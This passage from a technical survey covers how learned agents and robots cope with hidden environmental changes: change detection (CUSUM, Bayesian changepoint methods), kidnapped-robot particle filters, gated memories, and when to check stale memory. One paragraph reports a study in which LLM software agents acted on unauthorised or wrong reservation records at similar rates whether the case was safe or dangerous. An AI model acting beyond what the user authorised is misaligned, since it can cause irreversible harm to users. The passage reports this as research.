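Rød and colleagues deliberately left switches out of training and did not train a comparison network with them, so their experiment cannot show whether training with switches would help. The network that recovered fastest had trained on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones. But it did much worse when the test switched from quadratic to linear, so it had probably lost some of its ability to handle linear functions rather than become better at revising.

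### Networks that learn to allow for hidden switches

Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences with unannounced changes. Each sequence had 256 zeros and ones, like tosses of a biased coin. The program occasionally drew a new bias, which is the probability of a one, without marking the change in the sequence. At every step, the network gave a probability for the next digit.

They trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, versions of both with an added memory stack, and a transformer, using four patterns of switching:

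- Regular switches came at a fixed interval, such as every 20 steps.
- Random uniform segments had lengths drawn from 1 to 256 with equal probability.
- In the PTW pattern, the sequence switched at its midpoint with probability 0.5. If it did, each half switched at its own midpoint with probability 0.5, and so on. Sequences of 256 digits had four switches on average, and half had none.
- In the LIN pattern, a switch became less likely the longer a segment had lasted. Its probability was 1/2 at the segment's first step, 1/4 at the second and 1/20 at the tenth.

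The PTW and LIN patterns each have an exact Bayesian predictor of the same name. Genewein and colleagues also used an "oracle" that is given the time of every switch. It restarts its count of zeros and ones at each switch but still has to estimate the new bias. They scored each predictor by how much its total log loss exceeded that of a predictor that is always given the current bias. The scores covered 10,000 sequences and ten training runs per network.

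On LIN sequences, every network in every run matched the exact predictor almost perfectly. On PTW sequences, the best run of every network came close to the optimum, except for the plain recurrent network, which did slightly worse. The LSTM therefore learned to respond to hidden switches much as a Bayesian filter would, without being given a hazard rate or told when a switch had occurred.

When switches came at regular intervals, the networks did as well as the oracle because they had learned when to expect them. No predictor could do that well by detecting switches from the digits alone. If somebody rearranged the training workshop every 50 steps, a robot could similarly learn to discard its memory at steps 50, 100 and 150. It would look excellent at detecting change, but in a workshop with irregular moves it would probably discard correct positions on schedule and trust wrong ones in between.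 The agent that handled fixed corridors but failed random ones may have had the same kind of problem.

A network trained on one pattern of change predicts less well on another. Networks trained on LIN sequences closely followed the exact LIN predictor even on random uniform segments, where that predictor is no longer optimal. Networks trained on random uniform segments predicted those segments better than the exact LIN predictor did. Networks trained on PTW sequences did slightly better on random uniform segments than the exact PTW predictor, but those that had matched that predictor best in training tended to transfer worst. Much of the drop in performance therefore comes from learning the training pattern correctly.

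Genewein and colleagues also tested networks on sequences of up to 4,096 digits after training on 256. All of them got worse, but the LSTMs degraded least and none failed completely. In one example with 512 digits and no switches, the LSTM's loss was highest around steps 128 and 384. Step 128 was the most likely time for a switch in training, and 384 is three times that. Even when switches are random, a network can partly learn when to expect them if some times are more likely than others.

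Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, found near-ideal behaviour in tasks with richer observations. They trained transformers on lists of 30 examples from a linear function that changed once, somewhere between positions 10 and 20, and on the path of a moving system whose dynamics changed once. In both tasks, networks not given the exact time of the change closely matched the exact Bayesian average over possible times. Their errors still rose to almost ten times the usual level at the change, because the first prediction after it relied on the old function. Before the change, they were also less accurate than a network given its exact time, because they had to allow for the possibility that it had already happened.

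Good training sometimes teaches a network to use old evidence rather than discard it. In another version of the task, the new function was nearly the old one with its sign reversed. The transformer, which had advance information about when the change would come, learned to use the old examples to predict the new function. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for some forgetting when tasks drift gradually. In a simplified analysis of a transformer with an adjustable forgetting factor, training error is lowest when the factor is below 1, where 1 means no forgetting.

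### From prediction to action

A predictor receives relevant evidence at every step regardless of what it does, while an agent chooses its actions and learns from rewards that may arrive much later.

In an early experiment, *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) found that a reinforcement learning agent could adjust to different hazard rates. The agent, an LSTM, chose between two options, one paying out with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. The value of p jumped often in some 100-step episodes and rarely in others. The LSTM received its last action, the resulting reward and the step number, but nothing that identified the type of episode.

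To estimate how quickly the agent revised its beliefs, Wang and colleagues fitted its choices with the rule

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

A larger learning rate α gives recent rewards more weight. The best-fitting α for the LSTM was higher in episodes with frequent jumps, although the network's weights were fixed. Fitting choices from a simple learner with a constant α of 0.5 correctly showed no such adjustment. The LSTM also earned more than that learner, even though 0.5 was the best constant rate for these episodes on average.

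The task made silent changes easier to detect because the two payoff probabilities added up to 1, so every choice gave evidence about both options. The robot, by contrast, learns nothing about the red cube while it works elsewhere.

Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, proved that transformers can approximate established strategies for changing environments, and in experiments their transformers matched or beat existing algorithms. *A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (2026) describes a two-part network that learned to infer changes in a hidden rule. Each rule lasted 3 to 25 trials in both training and testing, so the experiment did not test how the network would handle slower or faster change.

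### Showing the hidden state during training

Even in a well-designed training world, the training algorithm may fail to find a good policy. In *Learning Adaptive Exploration Strategies in Dynamic Environments Through Informed Policy Regularization*, Kamienny, Pirotta and colleagues (2020) help the algorithm by using information from the simulator that the finished agent will not have.

The IMPORT method trains two policies together. An informed policy receives a description of the current task, such as the length of a pole to be balanced, and converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. A recurrent policy must produce its own embedding from past observations and actions. The same final layers turn either embedding into an action. An additional loss penalises the squared distance between the two embeddings. After training, only the recurrent policy remains.

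The table compares IMPORT with a plain recurrent agent and with task inference, a method that trains the recurrent agent both to earn reward and to predict the description. At each step the hidden task changed with the given probability. Higher scores are better. Scores on Acrobot, a swinging-arm task, are negative, so the best are closest to zero.

| Task | Probability of change | Plain recurrent agent | Task inference | IMPORT |
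|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 0 | 81.3 | 90.4 | 96.4 |
| Pole balancing | 0.05 | 73.6 | 83.6 | 93.4 |
| Pole balancing | 0.1 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 97.2 |
| Acrobot | 0.01 | −406.4 | −278.4 | −112.2 |
| Acrobot | 0.05 | −459.0 | −223.6 | −101.7 |
| Bandit with 20 options | 0.05 | 30.5 | 32.2 | 42.3 |

In the bandit task, the plain recurrent agent trained for 40 million steps in a changing world and still scored below the 37.6 of UCB, a standard rule that makes no allowance for change. Convergence can therefore fail in practice. Most of IMPORT's gain in pole balancing and the bandit task depended on the additional loss. Without that loss, the score fell from 93.4 to 69.1 in pole balancing at a change probability of 0.05, and from 42.3 to 31.4 in the bandit task. These are averages over only three training runs, and the probability of change was the same in training and testing.

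The additional loss should also help with silent change, although Kamienny and colleagues did not measure this. Just after a silent move, the description contains information that the recurrent policy cannot have, so the network minimises the expected squared distance by outputting the average of the possible embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the embedding is +1 when the cube is in cell A and −1 when it is in cell B. With the hazard rate of 0.05 from the earlier example, a robot that saw the cube in A ten steps ago should output about 0.35, not 1. The loss therefore rewards the network for becoming less certain as a memory ages.

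A robot that always knows the cube's position never has to look for it, so copying its behaviour would not teach the recurrent policy to look. IMPORT reduces this risk by also training the recurrent policy on its own rewards. In a maze where the agent had to visit a sign to learn which of two goals was correct, IMPORT learned faster than the plain recurrent agent and task inference. However, the correct goal did not change within an episode.

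### Agents that learn a world model

Some agents also learn a model of the world and train their policy on experience generated by that model. In *Adaptive World Models*, Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues (2024) tested one such agent, Dreamer, on simulated walking robots whose task changed within an episode. They compared it with a version that infers a hidden task variable from the last 20 steps, and with a version that is given the true task, which served as an upper bound.

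When the robot's physics changed, the added task variable clearly helped with joint disturbances and changes in the weight of body parts, but made little difference with wind, friction or a disabled motor. When the target speed changed, plain Dreamer failed and the modified version did much better. But even the modified version failed when the target changed every 200 steps. Gospodinov and colleagues suspect that it takes too long to infer the new task, and are trying an update that gives older steps less weight.

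They attribute plain Dreamer's failure to its unstructured memory, but it may have failed simply because that memory didn't receive the reward. In their description, past rewards enter the task variable, while the ordinary memory state receives only observations and actions. If the target speed shows only in the reward, plain Dreamer cannot infer it. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward from their LSTM in simpler bandit tasks, it performed at chance. An engineer should therefore check that the memory receives evidence of a change before attributing a failure to its design.

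The modified agent also keeps the hidden task fixed during each imagined sequence of 15 steps. That is reasonable for slow change, but the policy never practises for a change within a sequence, even if such changes occur in the real environment. For the robot to learn from imagined experience that cubes can move unseen, the model has to include such moves.

### Building the training worlds

Run and Ding suggest checking whether the training data contain cases in which useful information becomes invalid, and whether the agent gets more reward by changing its behaviour. The engineer can count such cases episode by episode. At a hazard rate of 0.001, a given cube moves in only 18% of 200-step episodes, and in some of those the robot will not need that cube again. Training tasks should often require a cube after it has moved, and the robot should be able to find it.

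Change times should be random. The networks that learned a timetable are direct evidence for this, but randomness alone is not enough. Dudley and colleagues drew one change from positions 10 to 20 with equal probability, and their networks learned that range. The chance of a change at position 10 is 1 in 11, but if none has come by position 19, a change at position 20 is certain. Because there is only one change, the network can trust the new function completely afterward. A constant probability of change at every step, with repeated changes allowed, removes both clues. This choice is an inference from the theory. It is also a reason not to train on the earlier silent test for Color-Cubes, in which at most one cube moves.

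The hazard rate should vary between episodes, and the agent should have to infer it. Otherwise the agent learns one rate and applies it everywhere. Wang and colleagues' LSTM learned to adjust between two rates, but the experiments described here do not cover a wider range. One sensible choice is to draw rates evenly on a logarithmic scale, for example from 0.002 to 0.1, because an ideal agent's confidence depends on the logarithm of the odds of change. Episodes must also be long enough for the agent to see several changes. If refrigerators move less often than mugs in the real workplace, they should also move less often in training.

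Some episodes should contain no change. With a hazard rate of 0.05, only about one 200-step episode in 28,500 would be free of change, so the engineer has to add these episodes deliberately. Without them, an agent could learn that every memory soon goes stale and abandon correct ones. Half of Genewein and colleagues' PTW sequences had no switch, and their networks learned the pattern well, but they did not test how changing that share affected the results. Too many unchanging episodes would make the agent slow to accept a real change.

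Training should also mix full updates, partial updates and silent changes, because the agent will learn from the mixture how likely a change is when none is announced. If the hazard rate is 0.05 and the environment announces 80% of changes, the probability that a change happened during a silent step is 0.01/0.96, or about 1%. An ideal agent would therefore lose confidence in its memory much more slowly than if every change were silent. Dudley and colleagues compared different degrees of notice using separate networks, so the recommendation to train one agent on a mixture is still an inference from the theory.

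If the agent learns poorly in these worlds, the engineer can add a loss based on the cube's true position, which the simulator knows. Kamienny and colleagues' results support adding such a loss for changing physics and payoffs, but not yet for objects that move out of sight.

The final test should use hazard rates above and below the training range, different patterns of change and longer episodes. Run and Ding warn that an agent may pass simply by favouring recent evidence. They recommend bringing back an old state, changing the order of the evidence, adding outdated evidence, and removing the rewards that reveal a change. In the cube world, somebody could bring back an old state by returning the red cube to its first cell.

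Each result needs to be compared with two ideal beliefs, one that uses the test world's true rate and one that uses the training distribution as its prior. If the agent matches only the belief based on training, it has learned correctly from its training, and the engineer needs to change the training worlds. If it falls short of both, the fault is more likely in the network or the training algorithm.

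## Detecting a change and deciding what to discard

A network trained in environments with hidden changes may learn to revise its memory on its own. If it still falls short of the ideal belief, the engineer can add a change detector, a rule that compares observations with predictions and signals when the remembered state no longer explains the observations. A detector cannot react to a change that does not affect the observations. If someone moves the red cube unseen, the detector can help when the robot later looks at column 2, row 3. The robot must then decide whether the cube is really gone and, if so, how much of its other memory to doubt.

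### Prediction error as a change signal

The robot remembers a red cube in that cell, so it expects to see one there. The prediction error is the difference between what it expects and what it observes. When the prediction is a probability, the usual measure is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the robot gave to what it observed. If the robot was 90% sure of seeing the cube, seeing it has a surprise of 0.1 and not seeing it 2.3.

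Surprise alone is a poor test for change, because an observation can be rare for unrelated reasons. Suppose 1% of the camera's images contain a patch of glare, whether or not the cube is there. The glare has a surprise of 4.6, twice that of a missed cube, but it isn't evidence that the cube has moved. A better detector uses the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) again, this time for "moved" against "stayed". Glare is equally probable in both cases, so its LLR is zero.

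An agent trained only on reward has no output that predicts its next observation, but an engineer can train an extra output to do this from the memory state, which may already contain the necessary information. *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception* (2026) examines recurrent networks that processed musical compositions. The networks' states changed more when their predictions were further off. In larger networks, a linear readout could recover the prediction error from the state, but this was not apparent in networks with fewer than 32 units.

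The prediction has to depend on the memory the engineer wants to test. A model that predicts each image mainly from the previous one would accurately predict an empty patch of floor, even if the robot remembers a cube there.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the robot's camera misses the cube in 10% of looks if the cube is still there, and in 90% if it has moved. In the other 10% of looks after a move, the robot mistakes something else for the cube. A miss then has an LLR of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and a sighting has about −2.2.

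The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total W of this evidence. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, give the rule as

W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + LLR(n)), with W(0) = 0.

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a chosen threshold. A single miss raises W from 0 to 2.2, and a sighting on the next look brings it back to 0. Two misses in a row raise it to 4.4, which triggers the alarm if the threshold is 4.

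W never falls below zero, so old sightings do not offset new misses. Without this floor, a hundred sightings would take the total to −220, and the robot would need 102 misses to raise the alarm. It would have the same problem as the earlier robot that assumed a hazard rate of zero.

The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. The table shows the averages for this camera, assuming that looks are independent.

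| Threshold | Misses in a row that trigger an alarm | Looks until a false alarm, if the cube stays | Looks until an alarm, once the cube has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 110 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 1,020 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 4 | 9,220 | 4.8 |

Each extra miss required before an alarm makes false alarms about nine times rarer and delays detection by about one and a quarter looks. That is a good tradeoff for a robot that tracks many objects. If it looks at fifty objects once per round, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every two rounds, and a threshold of 8 gives one about every 180 rounds.

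Detection takes much longer when each observation contains little evidence. When false alarms are rare, Xie and colleagues give the average delay as roughly |log α|/D, where α is the false-alarm rate and D is the average LLR per observation after the change. They also report that no detector can do substantially better. In the cube example, D is 1.76. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the average of noisy readings with a standard deviation of 1 shifts from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th reading, so D is only 0.005. With a threshold of 2, the detector caught this shift after 60 readings. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it would have raised a false alarm at reading 112. A test that checks each reading separately would be poorly suited to this shift because no single reading stands out.

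When the detector monitors a recurrent network, its predictions should come from a saved copy of the memory state. Suppose the first miss lowers the network's predicted chance of a sighting from 90% to 50%. If the detector uses this new prediction, a second miss adds only log(0.9/0.5), or 0.6, and W reaches 2.8 instead of 4.4. The partial memory update would therefore delay the alarm that should trigger a full one.

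### Estimating when the last change happened

CUSUM needs to know in advance what observations will look like after a change. Bayesian online change-point detection can learn this as it goes. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, motivate it partly with robots that rely on old sensor data after somebody has closed a door or moved the furniture. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of observations since the last change. For each new observation, it does the following:

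1. It splits the probability of each run length. A share 1 − H goes to the possibility that the run continues and a share H to the possibility that a new run has begun, where H is the hazard rate.
2. It multiplies each possibility by the probability that it gave to the new observation.
3. It rescales the results to add up to 1.
4. It adds the observation to the record of each possible run.

Suppose the robot has seen the cube on eight looks in a row and is certain that all eight belong to one run. H is 0.05 per look. The robot doesn't know how often it will miss the cube during a run, so it starts each run by treating every miss rate as equally likely. After s sightings and m misses in a run, the probability that the next look is a miss is (m + 1)/(s + m + 2). That is 0.1 if the old run continues and 0.5 if a new one has started.

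The robot now misses the cube. The old run gets 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.095, and a new run gets 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. After rescaling, the probability that something has changed is 21%. A second miss raises it to 53% and a third to 78%. If the robot had known from the start that it misses a moved cube 90% of the time, the probability would have been 32% after one miss and 73% after two. Because it has to learn what the changed world looks like, the robot needs about one more look to reach a similar probability.

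The list of possible run lengths grows by one with every observation. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least likely ones, for example those with a combined probability below 0.0001. The average computation per observation then depends on how long runs usually last rather than on how long the robot has been operating.

Their method assumes that what holds after a change is independent of what held before. This is reasonable for the red cube alone. But if one run length covers the robot's entire memory, each new run also discards the positions of the blue and green cubes.

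*Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (Harrison, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to learned memories, including an LSTM. Its system, MOCA, keeps a separate copy of the hidden state for every possible run length. One copy has processed only the latest observation, another the latest two, and so on. MOCA averages the copies' predictions, weighted by the probability of each run length. After a change, the weight moves to copies that have never processed the outdated observations. If there was no change, the weight can move back because the old state still exists. Training can also adjust the LSTM and the detector together, since the weights on the copies change smoothly. However, the extra copies use more memory and computation, and MOCA receives the correct answer after every prediction, which a robot usually does not.

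In reinforcement learning, researchers have mostly used such detectors to find changes in the environment's rules. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives guarantees on false alarms and detection delay when transition probabilities and rewards change at unknown times. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) notes that work on changing environments often treats a change as visible once it affects recent rewards or transitions. In one test maze from *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021), a hidden goal moves without notice, but the reward at every step depends on the agent's distance from the goal, so the next reward contains evidence of the move. A robot working at the other end of the floor gets no such evidence about the red cube.

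### The kidnapped robot

Roboticists have studied a similar failure for decades. In the kidnapped robot problem, someone moves a robot to another place without any signal to the robot. *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots* (Thrun, Fox and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes this from the easier problem of starting with no position estimate, because a kidnapped robot may have a confident but wrong estimate of where it is.

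Many robots estimate their position with a particle filter. Each particle is a guess at the position, and the more particles there are in a place, the more likely the robot is to be there. When the robot drives, the filter moves every particle accordingly. When a sensor reading arrives, the filter weights each particle by how well it explains the reading, then draws a new set of particles, mostly copies of those with high weights. After enough readings, nearly all the particles are in one small area.

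Suppose a thousand particles surround the charging point when somebody carries the robot to a distant room. Every particle now fits the sensor readings very badly. But the filter rescales the weights to add up to 1, so if all the particles fit equally badly, each again gets a weight of a thousandth, and the filter's belief is as confident as before. The filter can't shift that belief to the distant room because it has no particles there to copy, and moving the existing ones by the distance the robot drives will not get them there.

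The evidence of the kidnapping is in the weights before rescaling. *Probabilistic robotics* (2005), a textbook, describes a repair that tracks their average, w, with one fast and one slow running average:

w_fast ← w_fast + α_fast × (w − w_fast)

w_slow ← w_slow + α_slow × (w − w_slow)

The filter places each new particle at random with probability max(0, 1 − w_fast/w_slow). It therefore adds random particles only when the short-term fit is worse than the long-term fit, and adds more as the short-term fit falls further. Any that land near the true position explain the readings well and multiply.

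Suppose α_fast = 0.1, α_slow = 0.001, and the average weight drops from 0.5 to 0.05 and stays there. The probability of placing a particle at random is then 9% after one reading, 37% after five and 58% after ten. If only one reading is bad, the filter replaces about 9% of its particles and soon returns to normal. The response is deliberately slow so that a brief burst of sensor noise does not make the robot abandon a good estimate. In the textbook's example, a referee moves a robot during a football match. The first landmark the robot sees in its new place triggers no random particles, but after several more it finds its position again.

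Adding random particles is equivalent to assuming a small probability of kidnapping at every step, much like the nonzero hazard rate that lets an ideal belief recover. Thrun and colleagues tested the method in 1,000 simulated runs, teleporting the robot at step 100. The plain particle filter never recovered. Adding random particles let it recover, but inefficiently, because most of them landed in the wrong place. Mixture-MCL recovered fastest. It generates some particles at positions that would explain the latest reading and weights them by how well they agree with the earlier belief.

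Thrun and colleagues also used recordings from Minerva, a robot that guided visitors around a Smithsonian museum, and inserted errors that made it lose track of its position. Mixture-MCL reduced the time the robot spent lost by as much as 70% compared with the plain filter, and by 32% compared with random particles.

This repair is not always on by default. In Nav2's *AMCL*, an open-source localisation program, α_fast and α_slow both default to 0, so the two averages never separate and the filter never adds random particles. Another open-source version, described in Ekumen's *AmclParams Struct Reference*, defaults to 0.1 and 0.001.

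### Blocked cameras and slow drift

The false-alarm rates in the CUSUM table assume independent looks, but real errors often come in runs. Visitors to the museum covered Minerva's camera with their hands and put dirt on its lens. A robot with a hand over its camera will miss the red cube on every look, and at a threshold of 4 it will conclude after two looks that the cube has moved. Raising the threshold only delays this mistake. The detector could also consider a third explanation, that the camera is blocked, in which case the robot would fail to see the walls too. A simpler remedy is to ignore looks in which the robot cannot recognise anything it expects to see.

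The opposite error is to miss a change because it is too small. Suppose the robot measures the cube's position along a shelf with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the engineer sets up CUSUM to detect a shift of 10 cm. A measurement x centimetres from the remembered position then has an LLR of 0.4 × (x − 5). If the cube moves 4 cm, the average LLR is −0.4, so W keeps falling back to zero and rarely reaches the threshold. On average, this detector accumulates evidence only for shifts larger than half the size it is designed for. The engineer can run a second detector designed for smaller shifts, but it will need more measurements.

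A detector can also adapt to a gradual change and miss it. The particle filter's slow average follows the quality of the fit, so a slow enough decline leaves little gap between the two averages. If the average weight fell steadily from 0.5 to 0.25 over 100,000 readings, the probability of adding a random particle would never exceed about 1%. Comparing the current average with a fixed reference, such as the average weight when the map was new, would reveal the decline.

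### How much to discard

Suppose the detector is right and the red cube has gone. How far the robot should still trust its memory of the blue and green cubes depends on how often cubes move together. Say that since the robot last looked, each cube had a 4% chance of being moved by accident, and there was a 1% chance that somebody tidied the floor and moved all of them. Before the robot looked for the red cube, its memory of the blue cube was 95% likely to be correct. Tidying accounts for about a fifth of the cases in which the red cube goes missing, so the memory of the blue cube is now only 77% likely to be correct.

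If the robot clears its whole memory, it treats the blue cube as equally likely to be in any of the 64 cells, so it gives up a position that is probably correct and has to search the floor. If it revises only the red cube, it stays 95% sure of the blue one, which is too confident. If someone has tidied up, it will make the same mistake twice more.

In this example, lowering confidence in everything by the right amount comes closest to the ideal belief. But it would also make the robot doubt the position of a refrigerator, which nobody moves when tidying. The robot would then have extra checks to make and no guidance on which items need them most.

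Later observations can restore confidence as well as reduce it. If the robot passes column 5, row 1 and sees the blue cube, it can conclude that nobody has tidied the floor. Its confidence in the green cube's position should then rise from 77% to 96%, although it hasn't looked at the green cube. A robot that cleared its memory would no longer have that position. Keeping a copy of the old memory for a while after an alarm, as MOCA does, is therefore safer.

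Another possible explanation for the missing red cube is that the robot has misjudged its own position. In that case, every remembered cube position may be correct, and the robot should revise its estimate of its own position instead. Looking at something that can't move, such as a doorway, would help the robot check this before it changes anything else.

A result from Thrun and colleagues is another reason not to rely only on the latest evidence. In a simulated task, a robot with 1% sensor noise had to locate an object. The average error was 238 cm for the plain particle filter, 293 cm for a filter that took all its guesses from the latest reading, and 24.6 cm for Mixture-MCL, which combined the two methods.

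### Why a recurrent state resists selective revision

In a table of objects, the robot can delete the red cube's row and leave the others alone. In a recurrent state, several facts usually share the same components. Suppose a network stores the column r of the red cube and the column b of the blue cube in two numbers:

h1 = r + b and h2 = r − b

With red in column 2 and blue in column 5, h1 is 7 and h2 is −3. The network can recover red's column as (h1 + h2)/2 and blue's as (h1 − h2)/2. If it sets h1 to zero to discard the red cube's position, the same formulas give −1.5 for red and 1.5 for blue, so both positions are lost.

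A forget gate cannot solve this by erasing less. If it multiplies h1 by f1 and h2 by f2, blue's column stays at 5 only if 7 × f1 + 3 × f2 = 10. Neither factor can exceed 1, so both must equal 1, and the gate then erases nothing. To move red from column 2 to column 4, the network has to add 2 to both components. It can learn to do this, but the right update depends on the old position, the new position and how the two facts are mixed. When the agent finds an empty cell, the new position is still unknown.

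Separate slots do not guarantee that facts are stored separately either. In the earlier probing experiments on ALER, the slot that received most of a write had almost no relation to the cue. The world model of Gospodinov and colleagues separates information more reliably, because it stores its estimate of the current task apart from the rest of the memory state. The estimate is based on a window of 20 steps, so the agent can revise it as older steps drop out, without erasing anything else. This works if the engineer knows in advance which part of the world will change. In the cube example, each cube would need its own variable and its own detector.

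### Memories that update on surprise

In some recurrent networks, prediction error determines when the network updates. *Fostering Event Compression using Gated Surprise* (Humaidan, Otte and Butz, 2020) trained a network to predict the output of a function that switched between four types every 5 to 12 steps. One layer produced a code for the current function, and a gate controlled when a new code passed to the layer that made the predictions. The network found out about each switch some steps too early in one version and exactly on time in the other.

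| Gate | Information came early | Information came on time |
|---|---|---|
| Always closed | 0.280 | 0.310 |
| Always open | 0.206 | 0.066 |
| Open only at switches | 0.059 | 0.055 |

The gate was very useful when the information came early, because it held the new code back until the network needed it, but a gate that was always open did almost as well when the information came on time. Humaidan and colleagues opened the gate at the true switch times, so this experiment did not test whether a network can detect a switch by itself.

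In a later paper, *Latent Event-Predictive Encodings through Counterfactual Regularization* (Humaidan, Otte and colleagues, 2021), the network computed surprise from its own errors. It was tested on sequences of letters that switched between repeating patterns every 10 to 30 steps. The network compared each error with a running average of recent errors and opened the gate when the difference was large. The gate opened immediately after each switch, but also several times between switches. Prediction error was lower than with a closed gate but higher than with perfectly timed openings.

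An extra training term reduced needless openings. Whenever the gate opens, the program calculates what the network would have predicted with the gate closed, and it penalises the opening if that prediction was better. The same comparison could train a robot not to discard memories without good reason. However, this version received advance signals of each switch, which a silent change does not provide. All versions also received information about which pattern would come next, so surprise only had to determine when to update. One gate controlled the whole code, and the paper suggests that overlapping events may need an array of gates.

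*AURA* (2026) uses surprise to limit how often a robot writes to its memory. A small network uses the current prediction error, scaled by its usual size, a summary of the camera image, and the last thing the robot read from memory to determine whether to write. If there is no write, the memory stays exactly as it was. This keeps irrelevant input from changing stored facts, but it also preserves stale facts whenever the evidence against them looks unremarkable, so an engineer who uses such a gate should test it on an empty cell.

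### Memories that record their own uncertainty

An agent with a surprise gate either updates its memory or leaves it alone. If the memory also stored a measure of uncertainty, the agent could instead keep the content and lower its confidence in it. Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, built a small version of this, modelled on the recurrent architecture RWKV. The memory state holds an estimate and its uncertainty, and the agent uses both to choose its actions.

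In Xiao's test, each episode has a hidden label, either −1 or +1, and the agent receives noisy readings of it. The amount of noise is also hidden and varies between episodes. At each step the agent can guess the label, for a reward of 1 or −1, or wait for another reading, which lowers its reward by 0.05. The table shows average rewards over three training runs, for the noise range used in training and for a harder one.

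| Agent | Training noise | Harder noise |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 | 0.630 |
| Plain recurrent state | 0.924 | 0.643 |
| Estimate and uncertainty | 0.919 | 0.650 |
| The same, with uncertainty also controlling how much the memory changes | 0.919 | 0.643 |
| The same, trained to match the exact belief | 0.921 | 0.634 |

Storing uncertainty made almost no difference. Its lead of 0.007 under harder noise is smaller than the variation between training runs. The agent without memory did nearly as well as the others, so the task could hardly have shown a large benefit from better memory. Letting uncertainty control the memory, the idea most relevant to stale information, did not increase the reward. Training the agent to match the exact belief reduced its reward under harder noise, which is a reason to test such extra losses outside the training range.

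The label never changes during an episode, so the experiment doesn't test silent change. A simple measure of uncertainty might not be enough to detect one. Suppose the agent keeps a running mean and spread that weight every reading equally. Five readings near +1 followed by five near −1 have a mean of about 0 and a spread of about 1. The same ten readings in random order have exactly the same mean and spread. In the ordered case the label has almost certainly flipped and the agent should guess −1, while in the random case it should wait for more evidence. To distinguish the two cases, the memory has to record when the readings stopped matching it, as CUSUM and the run-length method do.

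## Deciding when to check if no update comes

If somebody moves the red cube while the robot is at its charging point, no change detector can help until the robot looks at the cell again. Until then, the robot has to decide how much to trust its memory without any evidence against it.

### Why no memory can solve this

Compare two worlds. In one, the red cube stays at column 2, row 3. In the other, somebody moves it to column 4, row 7 at step 50. The robot needs the cube at step 60. The argument has four premises:

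- As long as the robot takes the same actions, it receives the same observations in both worlds until step 60.
- It starts with the same memory state in both, and each new memory state depends only on the previous one, the last action and the new observation.
- Its choice of action depends only on its memory state and current observation. If it also uses random numbers, they don't depend on which world it is in.
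- At step 60, the two worlds call for different actions.

The two memory states are equal at the first step, so the robot chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds. It then receives the same observation in both worlds, which makes the next memory states equal too, and so on up to step 60. The robot therefore goes to the old cell with the same probability, q, in both worlds.

Suppose that going to the old cell loses 10 if the cube has moved, and looking elsewhere loses 2 if it hasn't, each compared with the best action in that case. If the agent goes to the old cell with probability q, its expected loss is 10q if the cube has moved and 2(1 − q) if it hasn't. No value of q makes both zero. The larger of the two is smallest when q = 1/6, which gives an expected loss of about 1.67 in either case.

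This argument applies to any type of memory. Whether the agent used an LSTM, a transformer or a complete recording of every observation, its memory would contain the same information in both worlds.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove a version of this for software agents and show it in an experiment. Their agents had to carry out requests such as cancelling a flight reservation, using a search that returned only the first match. An instruction to do only what the user had authorised made most agents much more cautious. But how often each agent acted still differed by at most 9 percentage points between the harmless case, where one reservation matched, and the dangerous case, where two did. When the search also reported that there were two matches, the newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and never acted on the first.

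Small differences in what the robot observes allow only small differences in its behaviour. For example, if a faint sound accompanies 5% of moves and never occurs otherwise, the robot's probability of going to the old cell can differ by at most 5 percentage points between the world with a move and the world without one.

Checking lets an agent distinguish between two situations that otherwise look the same. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes tasks in which a reply leaves it unclear whether an operation took effect. Repeating the operation duplicates it if it took effect, and stopping leaves it undone if it didn't, but checking first succeeds in both cases. The benchmark's designers compare the complete observation histories of the two cases to make sure that nothing else reveals whether the operation took effect.

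The argument does not apply when an agent's memory treats two different histories as the same. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that such an agent must make errors if the two histories call for opposite, confident predictions. A better memory can fix that fault. After a silent change, however, the robot can only lower its confidence at the hazard rate, act more cautiously or check. Lowering its confidence helps only if it leads the robot to act more cautiously or check.

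### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the memory is stale, L the extra loss from acting on it if it is, and c the cost of a check. Assume for now that a check always gives the right answer. Acting without a check has an expected loss of p × L, while checking first costs c whatever the robot finds. The robot should therefore check when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

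Suppose the cube moves with probability 0.02 at each step and never returns. After t steps, the probability that the memory is stale is 1 − 0.98^t. If the loss L is 10 and c is 1, the robot should check when this probability exceeds 0.1. The probability is 0.096 after 5 steps and 0.114 after 6, so the robot should go straight to the remembered location if it needs the cube at step 5, but check first if it needs it at step 6. With the same c, it should check from step 3 if the loss is 20 and from step 12 if the loss is 5.

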